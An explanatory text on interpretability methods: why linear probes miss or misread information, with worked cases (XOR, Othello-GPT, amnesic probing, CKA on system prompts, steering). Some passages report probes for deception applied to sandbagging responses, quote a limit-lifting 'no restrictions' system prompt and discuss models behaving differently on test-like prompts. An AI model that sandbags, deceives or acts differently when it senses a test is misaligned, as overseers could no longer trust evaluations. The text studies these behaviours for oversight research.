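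Other results are more direct evidence against a stable signature, but they are also hard to interpret. When the researchers repeated the analysis with questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, only OLMo and Apertus kept the same best location. With a third set of tasks from various benchmarks, no model kept the same location throughout. But Noël's resampling showed that the best layer can move a lot by chance. The researchers also measured R at different stages of training in OLMo and an earlier Apertus model. Accuracy rose in both, but the average R over layers fell in OLMo and rose in Apertus. With one training run per model, this shows only that R and accuracy don't have to rise together.

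Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad conclude that their measurements identify no transferable signature at the sensitivity they tested. They say that this doesn't establish equivalence and that moderate effects remain possible. Larger effects also remain possible, because the full procedure missed even the largest signals they injected.

More questions per subject would help little, because the subjects are the units of inference. If the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of subjects, detecting an advantage of 0.05 with 80% power at the 5% level would take about 140 subjects, but MMLU has 57.

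## Why a probe can miss information that is present

Suppose a probe classifies 50% of 10,000 independent held-out prompts correctly. That sample is large enough that the probe's true accuracy must be close to 50%. But the result applies only to one type of probe, trained on one label, at one layer, with one way of combining token positions. The activations could contain the information in a form that this type of probe can't decode, or that it couldn't learn to decode from its training prompts.

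### Nonlinear encoding

Suppose two numbers in the activation, x and y, are each +1 or −1, and the four resulting clusters at (±1, ±1) are equally common. The label is the product x·y, so it is positive when x and y agree and negative when they differ. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") problem.

For any linear probe s = w₁x + w₂y + b, the scores of the two positive clusters add up to 2b, and so do the scores of the two negative clusters. To classify all four clusters correctly, the probe would need the first sum to be positive and the second to be negative, as with the negated adjectives earlier. This is impossible because the sums are equal. A linear probe can still classify three clusters correctly. For example, s = x + y − 1 misclassifies only (−1, −1), so it is 75% accurate.

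Fitting a probe usually won't find even this line. Both classes average to (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. Logistic regression does no better, because it minimises a convex loss. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that if the class averages are equal, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activation, for any convex loss. This is because the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that class's average score, and here that score is b for both classes.

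AUROC is 0.5 for every choice of w, including the line with 75% accuracy. That line gives the two positive clusters scores of 1 and −3 and gives both negative clusters a score of −1, so a positive example scores higher than a negative one exactly half the time.

Language models sometimes compute the XOR of two features, which makes it linearly readable. In an informal experiment with LLaMA-2-13B, each statement began with "Alice:" or "Bob:" and either did or didn't contain "not". A linear probe could read the XOR of these two features almost perfectly, though the model had no obvious use for it. After the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, the probe's accuracy no longer exceeded 75%. Whether a linear probe fails on an XOR label therefore depends on what the model has computed by the layer being probed.

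Curvature is a milder obstacle. If the activations lie on a sphere of radius 1, two classes on opposite sides are π apart along the surface but only 2 apart in a straight line, and a linear probe can use only the straight-line distance. If each class has a standard deviation of 2 along that line, the AUROC can't exceed 0.76. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) derives this kind of ceiling and reports that it doesn't apply to nonlinear probes.

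A researcher can check for nonlinear encoding by fitting a nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, to the same activations. *Refit the Probe* (2026) did this with models trained on artificial sequence tasks. For one group of models, a linear probe had scored 0.560 and 0.572 at two layers, and the neural network scored lower, at 0.525 and 0.517. Using a linear probe therefore probably didn't cause the weak result. If a nonlinear probe succeeds, the researcher still has to use a control task or an untrained model to rule out that the probe learned the task by itself. Even then, the model's encoding may turn out to be linear, as it did in a model of the board game Othello.

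### The wrong label: Othello

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The model never saw a board, but after training on 20 million random games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To find out whether the model tracked the board, Li and colleagues fitted probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The table shows the lowest error rate across layers.

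| Probe | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Small neural network | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The neural network probe barely beat the linear probe on the untrained model, so the network wasn't working out the board by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that if the model represented the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

The linear probe probably separated empty squares from occupied ones but recovered little information about colour. About 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and assigned colours at random to the rest would be right about 76% of the time. The linear probe's best accuracy was slightly higher, at about 80%.

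In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda noticed neurons that responded to one pattern of colours on odd moves and the opposite pattern on even moves. The model predicts moves for both players, so whether a disc belongs to the player about to move is a more useful feature than its colour. Let m be +1 for that player's discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m·t = 1 and white when m·t = −1, so colour is the XOR of two features that the model could represent linearly.

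In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty" and fitted new linear probes. The best accuracy at any layer was:

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Small neural network | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

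They also added the new directions to the model's activations to make a disc change sides. After this edit, the model's predicted moves averaged 0.10 errors relative to the edited board, compared with 2.72 without it. The earlier, more complicated edits, based on the neural-network probe, averaged 0.12 errors. This makes it unlikely that the new labels just happened to suit the probe.

Nanda suspects that the neural network probe had read m and t from the activations and combined them itself. The probe's success was good evidence that the information was there but misleading about how the model encoded it. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected a nonlinear one. Later work, such as *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), treats the board representation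 as linear.

Nanda found that linear probes for colour were nearly perfect when fitted only on odd moves or only on even moves, and that they transferred reasonably well to the other moves once their output was flipped. A single probe fitted on all moves failed because the two directions cancelled out. Similarly, if a prompt condition reverses a direction, as in the 180° rotation described earlier, a probe fitted on both conditions together can fail to detect a property that is easy to read in each. Researchers can check for this by refitting the probe within each condition and by trying labels defined relative to the speaker, the turn or the task.

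### The wrong layer or token position

A probe may read a layer where the model has not yet computed a property, or a different token from the one that holds the information. In Heidari and colleagues' results for Nemotron, for example, the middle layers separated the prompts only when scores were averaged over tokens. Ferrara found that probe accuracy can also improve after the layer where the information first appears. At the layer where Ferrara altered the activations, linear probes detected the change with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another. At the deeper layers tested, up to the last one before the model's answer, the probes made no errors on held-out examples.

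The check is to scan layers and positions, with the maximum statistic to account for the search.

### Pooling that averages the signal away

Averaging over tokens avoids choosing a position but can weaken the signal. Suppose the class means are 3 standard deviations apart at one token, which gives an AUROC of 0.983, and the other 99 tokens carry no signal. Averaging all 100 tokens divides the gap by 100. If the noise is independent between tokens, averaging also divides its standard deviation by 10, and the AUROC falls to 0.58. If the noise is the same at every token, its standard deviation doesn't shrink, and the AUROC falls to 0.51.

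In a 2026 forum experiment, the pooling rule changed the direction of a result about deception. The experimenter fitted probes on 287 role-played responses labelled as honest or deceptive, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They then applied the probes to 912 responses from a dataset on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One probe used the average over the whole response and another used the average over its last four tokens. The experimenter also replaced each response with a fixed sentence that gave the same answer. The AUROCs were:

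| Tokens averaged | Original response | Fixed sentence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

On the original responses, the whole-response probe mostly ranked honest answers as more deceptive than dishonest ones, while the four-token probe did slightly better than chance. The fixed sentence raised one AUROC and lowered the other. These changes differed by 0.400, with a 95% interval from 0.350 to 0.448. The experimenter had chosen the four-token window on a different Llama model and settled the main comparison before analysing this model, so the difference is unlikely to come from choosing a window that favoured this result.

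The cause of the effect is less clear. Each pooling rule had its own fitted probe, so the effect may come from the fitted direction as well as from the tokens scored. The fixed sentence also removed the reasoning that had determined each response's label. A score based only on each question's source dataset had an AUROC of 0.946, so the labels were heavily confounded with the source.

The responses came from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that had built its own deception probe. In the experimenter's original study, a control for reproducing Apollo's results scored 0.9365, just below its threshold of 0.94. The pipeline also differed from Apollo's in its pooling and fitting, so its results aren't a test of Apollo's probe. The experimenter later corrected an error in how the code split some training responses, which changed the difference only from 0.400 to 0.395.

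To check whether the pooling rule made the probe miss the information, researchers can fit a separate probe for each of at least two rules, such as the last token and the average over tokens, and report all the results.

A signal can also be diluted across prompts, when only some of them carry the feature that the label is supposed to capture. Hai and Li consider a case where a share α of the texts contain a demographic marker and the rest are neutral. Even if the probe separates the marked texts perfectly, it can only guess when both texts in a pair are neutral, so the AUROC can't exceed

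1 − (1 − α)²/2

With α = 0.1, the limit is 0.595. Hai and Li confirmed on real models that a nonlinear probe doesn't help here. Testing the probe separately on prompts that clearly contain the feature checks for this problem.

### Too little training data

A large test set measures a probe's accuracy precisely, but it doesn't make the probe any better. Suppose activations have d = 4,096 numbers with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and the class averages are δ = 3 apart. The best possible AUROC is again 0.983. With m training prompts per class, each of the d weights in a difference-of-means probe has an error variance of 2/m, and the gap along the fitted direction is roughly

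δ² / √(δ² + 2d/m)

This gives the following AUROCs on new prompts:

| Training prompts per class | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 |
| 50 | 0.69 |
| 500 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 |

Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the numbers will differ in practice. A learning curve, which shows held-out performance for increasing amounts of training data, helps check whether the probe had enough data. If performance is still rising at the largest amount, a weak result may only mean that the probe needed more data. A flat curve at chance is less conclusive, since a probe can need a lot of data before it improves at all.

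### A task the probe could not solve

Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, encountered most of these problems while testing whether a language model's activations, just before it makes a choice, contain information about the path it is about to reject. Each prompt described a network of states with arbitrary names. Two opening actions, A and B, led to separate branches with different rewards, and Gemma-4-31B had to answer with the letter of the better action. In a preliminary check, the model chose correctly in 48 of 60 networks of the depth used in the main test.

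The probe had to pick out the second state on the rejected branch from six candidates. Because the names changed from prompt to prompt, it could not learn a fixed direction for each answer. It instead gave each candidate c a score

s(c) = zᵀ·U·Vᵀ·e(c)

where z is the activation before the answer, e(c) is a vector for the candidate's name, and U and V are fitted matrices. For e(c), Sion used the vectors that the model looks up for the name's tokens, before any layer has processed them.

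The main test used pairs of prompts that differed in the rejected branch but had the same best action. A pair counted as correct only if the probe was right on both prompts. Independent random guesses would achieve this 1/36 of the time (about 0.028). Sion preregistered the hypothesis, analysis and success criterion, and evaluated the sealed test set once.

The probe failed because it had to beat four baselines and beat only one, which had scored zero. It was correct on 2.0% of 293 pairs (95% interval 0.7% to 3.8%). A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, was correct on 19.5%.

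#### The flaw in the instrument

Sion then tested the probe on an easier task, identifying the first state on the chosen branch. The probe couldn't do this reliably, even though the prompt stated which action led there. Ordinary linear probes on the same activations read the model's choice with 0.97 to 1.00 accuracy. The activations were therefore usable, and the fault was probably in the candidate vectors, which contained no information about a name's role in the prompt.

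Using the activations recorded where each name appeared in the prompt fixed this. The probe identified the first chosen state about 96% of the time, and its paired accuracy on the rejected state rose to 0.688. But this result was also uninformative, because the second step had only two states, one on each branch, so anything that identified the chosen one could find the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 0.818. Sion cancelled a planned second confirmatory test because more data can't separate two explanations that predict the same answers.

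#### The repaired design

In the new design, the rejected branch split into two paths of equal length. One led to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the paired prompt swapped them. The model's choice and the list of candidates were the same in both prompts. In the main condition, the swapped rules came after the candidates' names, so the candidate vectors were also bit-for-bit identical. A decoder that used only the choice and those vectors would therefore give the same answer to both prompts and could be right on only one. Doing better than 50% would require information from the activation before the answer.

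Sion first planned to count the pairs in which both answers were correct and to compare that share with 25%. This is the chance level only if the two guesses are independent:

| Guesses within a pair | Both correct | Accuracy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 0% | 50% |
| Independent | 25% | 50% |
| Always opposite | 50% | 50% |

In simulations where the guesses were always opposite and contained no information, the planned test found a significant effect every time. Before recording any activations for the new design, Sion switched to accuracy per prompt, where chance is 50%. The new test grouped prompts built from the same network into families and randomly flipped the sign of each family's average deviation from 50%. In simulations, its false positive rate was 2.2% to 2.5%, against a nominal 2.5%.

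The main positive control required the probe to identify the first chosen state among twelve candidates at least 80% of the time. In the first run, it did so 39.9% of the time. Accuracy on the rejected path was 0.479, but Sion classified that result as inconclusive because the probe had failed the control.

Two changes repaired the probe. The first run had used layer 56, selected by results on the rejected path that were themselves near chance. At layer 40, the control's accuracy was 75.2%. It had also risen with the amount of training data, from 39.4% with about 218 prompts to 62.1% with 421 and 75.2% with 852. Sion collected more data, selected layer 40 using only the control, and tested the probe on new families:

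| What the probe had to identify | Chance | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chosen state (control) | 0.083 | 0.886 | 0.855 to 0.915 |
| Continuation of the chosen path (control) | 0.5 | 0.756 | 0.720 to 0.795 |
| Continuation of the rejected path | 0.5 | 0.521 | 0.480 to 0.557 |

The last result, from 141 families, had a p-value of 0.18. Accuracy on the rejected path was 0.703 when the swapped rules came before the candidates' names, which allowed the candidate vectors to differ.

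Sion concludes that the probe did not detect the rejected continuation in the main condition, but that this doesn't rule out the model representing it. Sion also doesn't take the 0.703 result as evidence that the model simulates the rejected path, since the model could encode the changed rules without simulating anything. The repaired experiment was exploratory. Sion decided against a confirmatory test because, even with 600 families, its power would have been only about 0.35 if the true accuracy was about 0.52.

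The positive controls make the null result more informative than the original failure, but they were easier than the main task in one important way. The 0.756 accuracy for the chosen path came from all versions of the prompts, including those where the candidate vectors could help. Those vectors were identical for the chosen path in only 26 families, where accuracy was 0.712, with an interval from 0.596 to 0.827. This is the fairest comparison with 0.521, but Sion ran it after seeing the other results. It suggests that the chosen path is easier to read than the rejected one, but a new study would be needed to confirm this.

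A null result without a positive control is harder to interpret. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) reports such a result from a study of how a theory's format affects the code a model writes for it. The researchers ruled out two possible artefacts, but they acknowledge that this doesn't show their method was sensitive enough to find an effect.

### The order of the checks

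The first checks are those that take the least effort and those that could make later checks meaningless. Any check that involves searching for a better result on the target needs either new test prompts or a permutation test that includes the search.

1. Check that the probe could solve the task. Run it on artificial activations that contain the answer in a simple form, and look for other variables that give the answer away, such as the chosen state in Sion's first design.
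2. Run a positive control through the same pipeline, with the same number of training prompts. It should be about as hard to read as the target.
3. If the control fails, plot its learning curve, then try other layers, token positions and pooling rules. Use the control to choose between them, on data kept apart from the final test.
4. If the control passes and the target is still at chance, scan layers, positions and pooling rules for the target too, because it may be readable in a different place from the control.
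5. Refit the probe inside each condition and try other definitions of the label.
6. Fit a nonlinear probe last, with a control task or an untrained model for comparison. It usually needs more data than a linear probe, and if it succeeds, the next step is to look for a simpler label that a linear probe can read, as Nanda did with Othello.

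## Whether the model uses what a probe can read

Even if a probe passes every check and reads a property almost perfectly, the result only supports the claim that the information can be decoded from the activations. It doesn't show that the model's later layers use the information, or that this use changes the behaviour the researcher cares about. For example, a model's activations might reveal whether a user writes British or American English. Later layers may use this to choose between "colour" and "color" even if it has no effect on whether the model refuses a dangerous request.

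A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. Belinkov attributes this to how researchers build probes. They fit the probe after the model has been trained, without involving the model's own output. To test whether the model uses the information, they have to change the activations and measure the effect on the output, as Nanda and colleagues did when they switched an Othello disc from one player to the other in a model's representation of the board.

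### Properties the task does not need

Networks can encode properties that are useless for their task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In one training set, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained comparison networks on the same number of sentence pairs, but with mixed tenses.

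A probe then had to tell past from present tense in new sentences, where guessing would get 50%. For one network, the probe got 82.9% when the network had been trained on mixed tenses and 82.8% when it had been trained on the past tense alone. The gap was at most 3 points in the other networks and when the probe had to tell singular from plural subjects or objects.

Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the two accuracies fell to 63.8% and 63.1%, still above chance and nearly equal. The researchers had sorted the sentences by tense automatically, and their labels matched the original ones only 89% of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained in the past-tense set.

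An artificial task avoids that problem. The network had to judge whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance. The probe did worse when the network had fewer numbers to store each string. These networks predate transformers and the probes were small neural networks, but the result fits Nikolaou and colleagues' proof that language models almost never lose the difference between two prompts.

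### Removing a property

Removing a property and measuring the damage is a more direct test. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts words from their context. Their removal method, iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the property from the activations.
2. Scale the direction it uses to length one and remove it with the formula from Jalal-Kamali's experiment, h − (h·w)w. A property with several classes loses one direction per class.
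3. Fit a new classifier on what is left and remove its directions too, because a property can be spread over many directions.
4. Stop when a new classifier does at most one percentage point better than always choosing the most common label.
5. Pass the remaining activations to the layer that predicts words and measure its accuracy.

Removing hundreds of directions would harm any model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random ones. The table shows the results for BERT's last layer, which has 768 dimensions. Word accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

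| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
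| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes could read the start and end of phrases well, yet removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Removing coarse part of speech lowered word-prediction accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that the removed directions matter for predicting words.

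The result for grammatical role is much weaker than the 87-point drop in accuracy suggests. Removing random dimensions caused an 82-point drop by itself, because only 30 dimensions remained. Elazar and colleagues list grammatical role among the properties that matter for word prediction. But when they hid the word that BERT had to predict, accuracy was the same, 4.67%, whether they removed grammatical role or random dimensions. By their own criterion, that is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical role.

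They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.871). With only six properties, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level. The phrase boundary result is enough to show that a property a probe can read need not matter to the model, but six properties are too few to show that probe accuracy and importance are unrelated.

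### When removal damages something else

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe's direction may include features other than the property it is trained to detect, even when that property alone would be enough for a perfect probe.

Suppose a model predicts a person's profession from a number m and ignores a second number p, whose sign gives the person's gender. Four kinds of text are equally common, with (m, p) equal to

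(1, 1), (−1, −1), (−1, 3) and (1, −3)

The score s = p identifies gender perfectly, with the nearest examples at a distance of 1 from the boundary. The score s = (m + p)/√2 is also perfect, and it puts every example 1.41 from the boundary. A classifier that maximises the distance to the nearest example will therefore use the second score, and so will logistic regression with a vanishing penalty. The resulting gender probe gives profession the same weight as gender.

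Removing this direction replaces m with (m − p)/2, which is 0 for the first two kinds of text. The model never used gender, but its profession predictions are now no better than chance on half of the texts, so its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model had relied on gender.

The random-direction control wouldn't catch this mistake. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction contains almost none of m, so removing it would look harmless. Elazar and colleagues' second control, which gives the model the correct label of the removed property and retrains its final layer, would also miss the mistake. The retrained layer could compute the profession from (m − p)/2 and the gender label, so accuracy would return to 100% and the removal would seem to have taken out only gender.

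A difference of means would get this example right, because m averages zero for both genders. But it would tilt towards m if profession and gender were correlated overall, as they often are in real data.

Kumar and colleagues prove that a maximum-margin probe mixes in task features whenever those features also separate the examples closest to the boundary. They tested removing the property on three text-classification tasks and one artificial task. As the correlation between the property and the task grew, removal took out more of the task features, until the classifier performed at chance.

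The objection weakens conclusions from a drop in accuracy, such as the one for part of speech. It doesn't affect the result for phrase boundaries, because collateral damage can't explain why accuracy stayed the same.

### Patching, steering and CKA

Two other interventions are activation patching, which replaces an activation with a natural one, and steering, which leaves more of the activation intact. In patching, the researcher saves an activation from a run in condition A and substitutes it for the corresponding activation in a run in condition B. If the output becomes more like A's, something at that layer and position affects the behaviour, but patching doesn't identify what, because it transfers the whole activation. Steering adds a multiple of one direction to the activation, as Jalal-Kamali did. It tests only that direction, but a large multiple can produce activations that no real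 prompt would.

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) combined probes, patching and a measure of geometric similarity. They ran 100 queries under 20 system prompts in five categories: minimal, persona, safety, output format and subject area. In 14 models, probes identified the category with a mean accuracy of 97.8%, against 21% by chance. Yet safety prompts barely changed the geometry of the activations. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode safety instructions but don't deeply act on them.

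Their similarity measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X hold the activations for a query's tokens under one system prompt, with one row per token, and let Y hold those for the same tokens under another. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. This amounts to listing how similar every pair of tokens is under each prompt and comparing the two lists. CKA is 1 when the lists match up to a constant factor. Rotating or uniformly rescaling all the activations doesn't change it.

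Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its average CKA with the no-prompt run was below 0.95. On average, persona prompts changed 50.3% of layers, format prompts 44.5%, safety prompts 7.3% and minimal prompts 4.9%.

#### Why a high CKA doesn't mean inaction

If a system prompt adds the same vector to every token's activation, subtracting the column averages removes that vector, and CKA is exactly 1. A probe could still identify the prompt perfectly from the vector, and the model could act on it. Jalal-Kamali's steering added the same vector to every token, which would leave CKA at 1 at that layer, but it made clarifying responses much more common.

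CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which tokens vary most. Suppose the tokens vary along two independent directions, with variances of 100 and 20. If a prompt completely scrambles the second direction but doesn't change the first, CKA is 100²/(100² + 20²), or 0.96, and the layer would count as unchanged.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, found a related gap between decoding and similarity in a small network learning arithmetic. Fifteen measurements of the network at different points in training helped predict how it would respond to a change in its training settings. But when Truong used them to match points from separate training runs, 30% of placebo runs showed an advantage at least as large as the apparent one. A distance includes uninformative directions that a decoder can ignore.

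Usama and Chang also compared restrictive safety prompts with "You have no restrictions. Answer any question freely." CKA varied across layers in almost the same way for both kinds of prompt, with a mean correlation of 0.997. Usama and Chang infer that the prompts use identical computational pathways, but the correlation is also compatible with prompts that shift the activations in opposite directions. They prove that CKA has no first-order response to small changes, so its response depends on the square of the change. If one prompt adds a small change E to the activations and another adds −E, the two CKA values will be nearly equal.

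#### The same prompts in training and test

The 97.8% is also less informative than it seems. Usama and Chang evaluated the probe with five-fold cross-validation on 1,900 examples (100 queries under each of 19 system prompts). They don't report keeping all of a prompt's examples in one fold, and an ordinary shuffled or stratified split would put every prompt's exact text in both the training and test sets.

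The probe could then memorise the category of each of the 19 prompts, as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. The safety category includes the prompt that removes all restrictions, so a probe that had learned what safety instructions have in common should misclassify it. Because the units of inference are the 19 prompts, a fair test would hold out whole prompts.

#### What the patching covered

For the patching test, Usama and Chang took the five layers with the lowest CKA and the five with the highest, and replaced their activations with those from the run without a system prompt. They measured the change in the share of output lines that looked like code. In 16 of 17 models, patching the low-CKA layers had a clearly larger effect. In the three largest models, the change was above 0.42 for the low-CKA layers and below 0.03 for the high-CKA layers.

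This is decent evidence that the low-CKA layers matter for output format. The test used only ten requests, all for Python code, so it doesn't show whether those layers affect refusals. The 100 queries in the main experiment were ordinary ones about facts, reasoning and creative writing, to which an instruction to refuse harmful requests would rarely apply. To support the claim that models don't act on safety prompts, the researchers would need to run harmful requests, patch the same layers and count the refusals.

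### A readable error that steering did not correct

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) tested whether an error that a probe can read can also be corrected. Llama-3.1-8B answered each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times. Liu called a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of the ten attempts. The other wrong answers came from missing facts or faulty reasoning.

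A probe on the last token of a finished answer separated overthinking from the other errors, but only weakly. Its accuracy was 71.6%, compared with 66.7% for always answering "not overthinking", and it detected only 34% of the overthinking cases. The abstract reports the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, but the balanced accuracy is 62.3%.

Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 test questions, varying the direction, layer and strength. None reliably raised accuracy. Steering along directions specific to each error type changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95% interval −2.8 to 2.4). An equivalence test with a margin of 2.5 points, fixed in advance, gave p = 0.039. Steering along the direction shared by all error types lowered accuracy by 12.1 points.

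A failed intervention is a null result and needs the same scrutiny as a probe at chance. The direction may be wrong, the layer may be too late, or the strength may be too low to matter or so high that it disrupts everything else. The model may also have a second copy of the information that the intervention didn't change. Liu puts the power of a single test at about 20%, and argues that an effect of 2.5 points or more would have almost no chance of leaving all 29 results near zero. Liu appears to treat the 29 tests as independent, although they share the same questions and many of the directions are related.

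As a positive control, Liu used the same code to steer the model towards refusing requests, and this worked (one-sided p = 0.008). Steering had also changed 38% to 56% of the medical answers in the conditions Liu re-examined, so it did affect the output. But refusal is one of the easiest behaviours to steer, so the control rules out broken code but doesn't show that the method could correct a reasoning error if the right direction existed.

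Liu also trained a small neural network to adjust the activations, which is a more relevant comparison. It corrected 140 answers and spoiled 104, a gain of 2.8 points (p = 0.025). This suggests that changing the activations can fix some errors, but that adding a fixed vector is too crude. The gain would not be statistically significant after correcting for all the interventions tried.

Liu also removed the overthinking direction. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points (p = 0.010), while removing each of ten random directions changed it by 0.3 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8. The direction seems to affect the answers, though ten random directions is a small sample for comparison. About 88% of it overlaps with a general direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, so Liu suggests that it is entangled with the computation that solves the problem. Liu acknowledges that the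 direction might also simply be necessary for correct reasoning.

Timing could also explain part of the failure. A probe on the last prompt token, before the model began its answer, was only 54.4% accurate, against 50% by chance. Most of what the main probe detects must therefore arise while the model writes, and some of it may be a consequence of the error. Such a signal can still help flag the error, even though it can't prevent it. A probe for correct answers had an AUROC of 0.610 on the test questions, better than the five uncertainty measures Liu compared it with.

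### Probe accuracy and grammar in 32 models

If models rely on the syntax that a probe reads, those with more readable syntax might be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* with 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their main probe is a linear transformation of the activations, trained so that the distance between two words matches their distance in the sentence's grammatical tree. Its score is the share of the tree's links that it recovers. They compared this score with the model's accuracy on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 sentence pairs in which the model should assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

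The probe's score did not significantly predict BLiMP accuracy (p = 0.117), nor did the scores of two other syntax probes (p = 0.157 and 0.998). Among 13 areas of grammar, only agreement of words such as "himself" gave a significant result after Holm's correction. The researchers distrust this result because a control probe trained on word meanings could also correlate strongly with one of the grammar tests.

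They conclude that syntax probes fail to predict grammatical performance. But the adjusted R² of 0.049 for the main probe corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.57, so the study doesn't rule out a fairly strong relationship. The uncertainty is probably larger than this interval suggests, because some of the models belong to the same families.

Comparing models is also an indirect test of use, because if all 32 models relied on the grammatical tree and represented it about equally well, their probe scores would vary too little to predict much. Agarwal and colleagues also looked at individual sentences. For difficult pairs, they checked whether the probe had found the link that determines the correct choice, such as the one between a subject and its verb. The probe's success in finding this link matched the model's success in choosing correctly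 only 40% to 60% of the time. This is evidence against treating a probe's success on a sentence as a sign that the model will handle that sentence correctly.

### When behaviour differs but the probe finds nothing

A probe can also miss a difference that affects the model's output. Suppose a model refuses 60% of a set of requests under one system prompt and 20% of the same requests under another, but a condition probe performs at chance. The model computes its output from its activations, so if the difference in refusals is larger than sampling noise, the activations must differ too.

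In the simplest case, the model starts its answer with either "Sorry" and refuses or "Sure" and complies. Comparing the scores of these two words is a linear probe on the last activation, as with the label words in Pecher and colleagues' study. If the model always picks the higher-scoring word, "Sorry" scores higher for 60% of the requests in one condition and 20% in the other. Used to classify the condition, this probe has a balanced accuracy of (60% + 80%)/2 = 70%. A fitted probe that performs at chance on the same activations has therefore missed a direction that the model uses.

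If the answers start the same way and diverge later, the last token of the prompt may show no difference, because the model can draw on any earlier position when it generates the later words.

Experiments by Elazar and colleagues suggest that a model can use information even when a probe for it has only random accuracy, although they write that it can't. They removed the coarse part of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, until linear classifiers there could do little better than guess, then ran the later layers as usual. Probes on those later layers recovered the part of speech with accuracies only 6 to 13 points below normal. The information must have survived in a form that the model could read but a linear probe at the earlier layer couldn't. Liu also cites Nadaf, who reports steering along a direction without being able to decode the property.

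But a difference in behaviour doesn't show which property the probe missed. A model may refuse more often on test-like prompts because they are formal or contain more dangerous requests. If a frozen probe for "being tested" gives the same scores in both conditions, the probe may be faulty, or the model may be responding to something else. The difference in behaviour contradicts only the broader conclusion that the model's state is the same in both conditions.

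Patching can help find what the probe missed. The researcher takes activations from the condition with more refusals and inserts them into matching runs from the other condition, one layer and token position at a time. If this raises the refusal rate at some layer and position, the activations there contain something that affects refusals, and that is where to fit a new probe and test it on fresh prompts.
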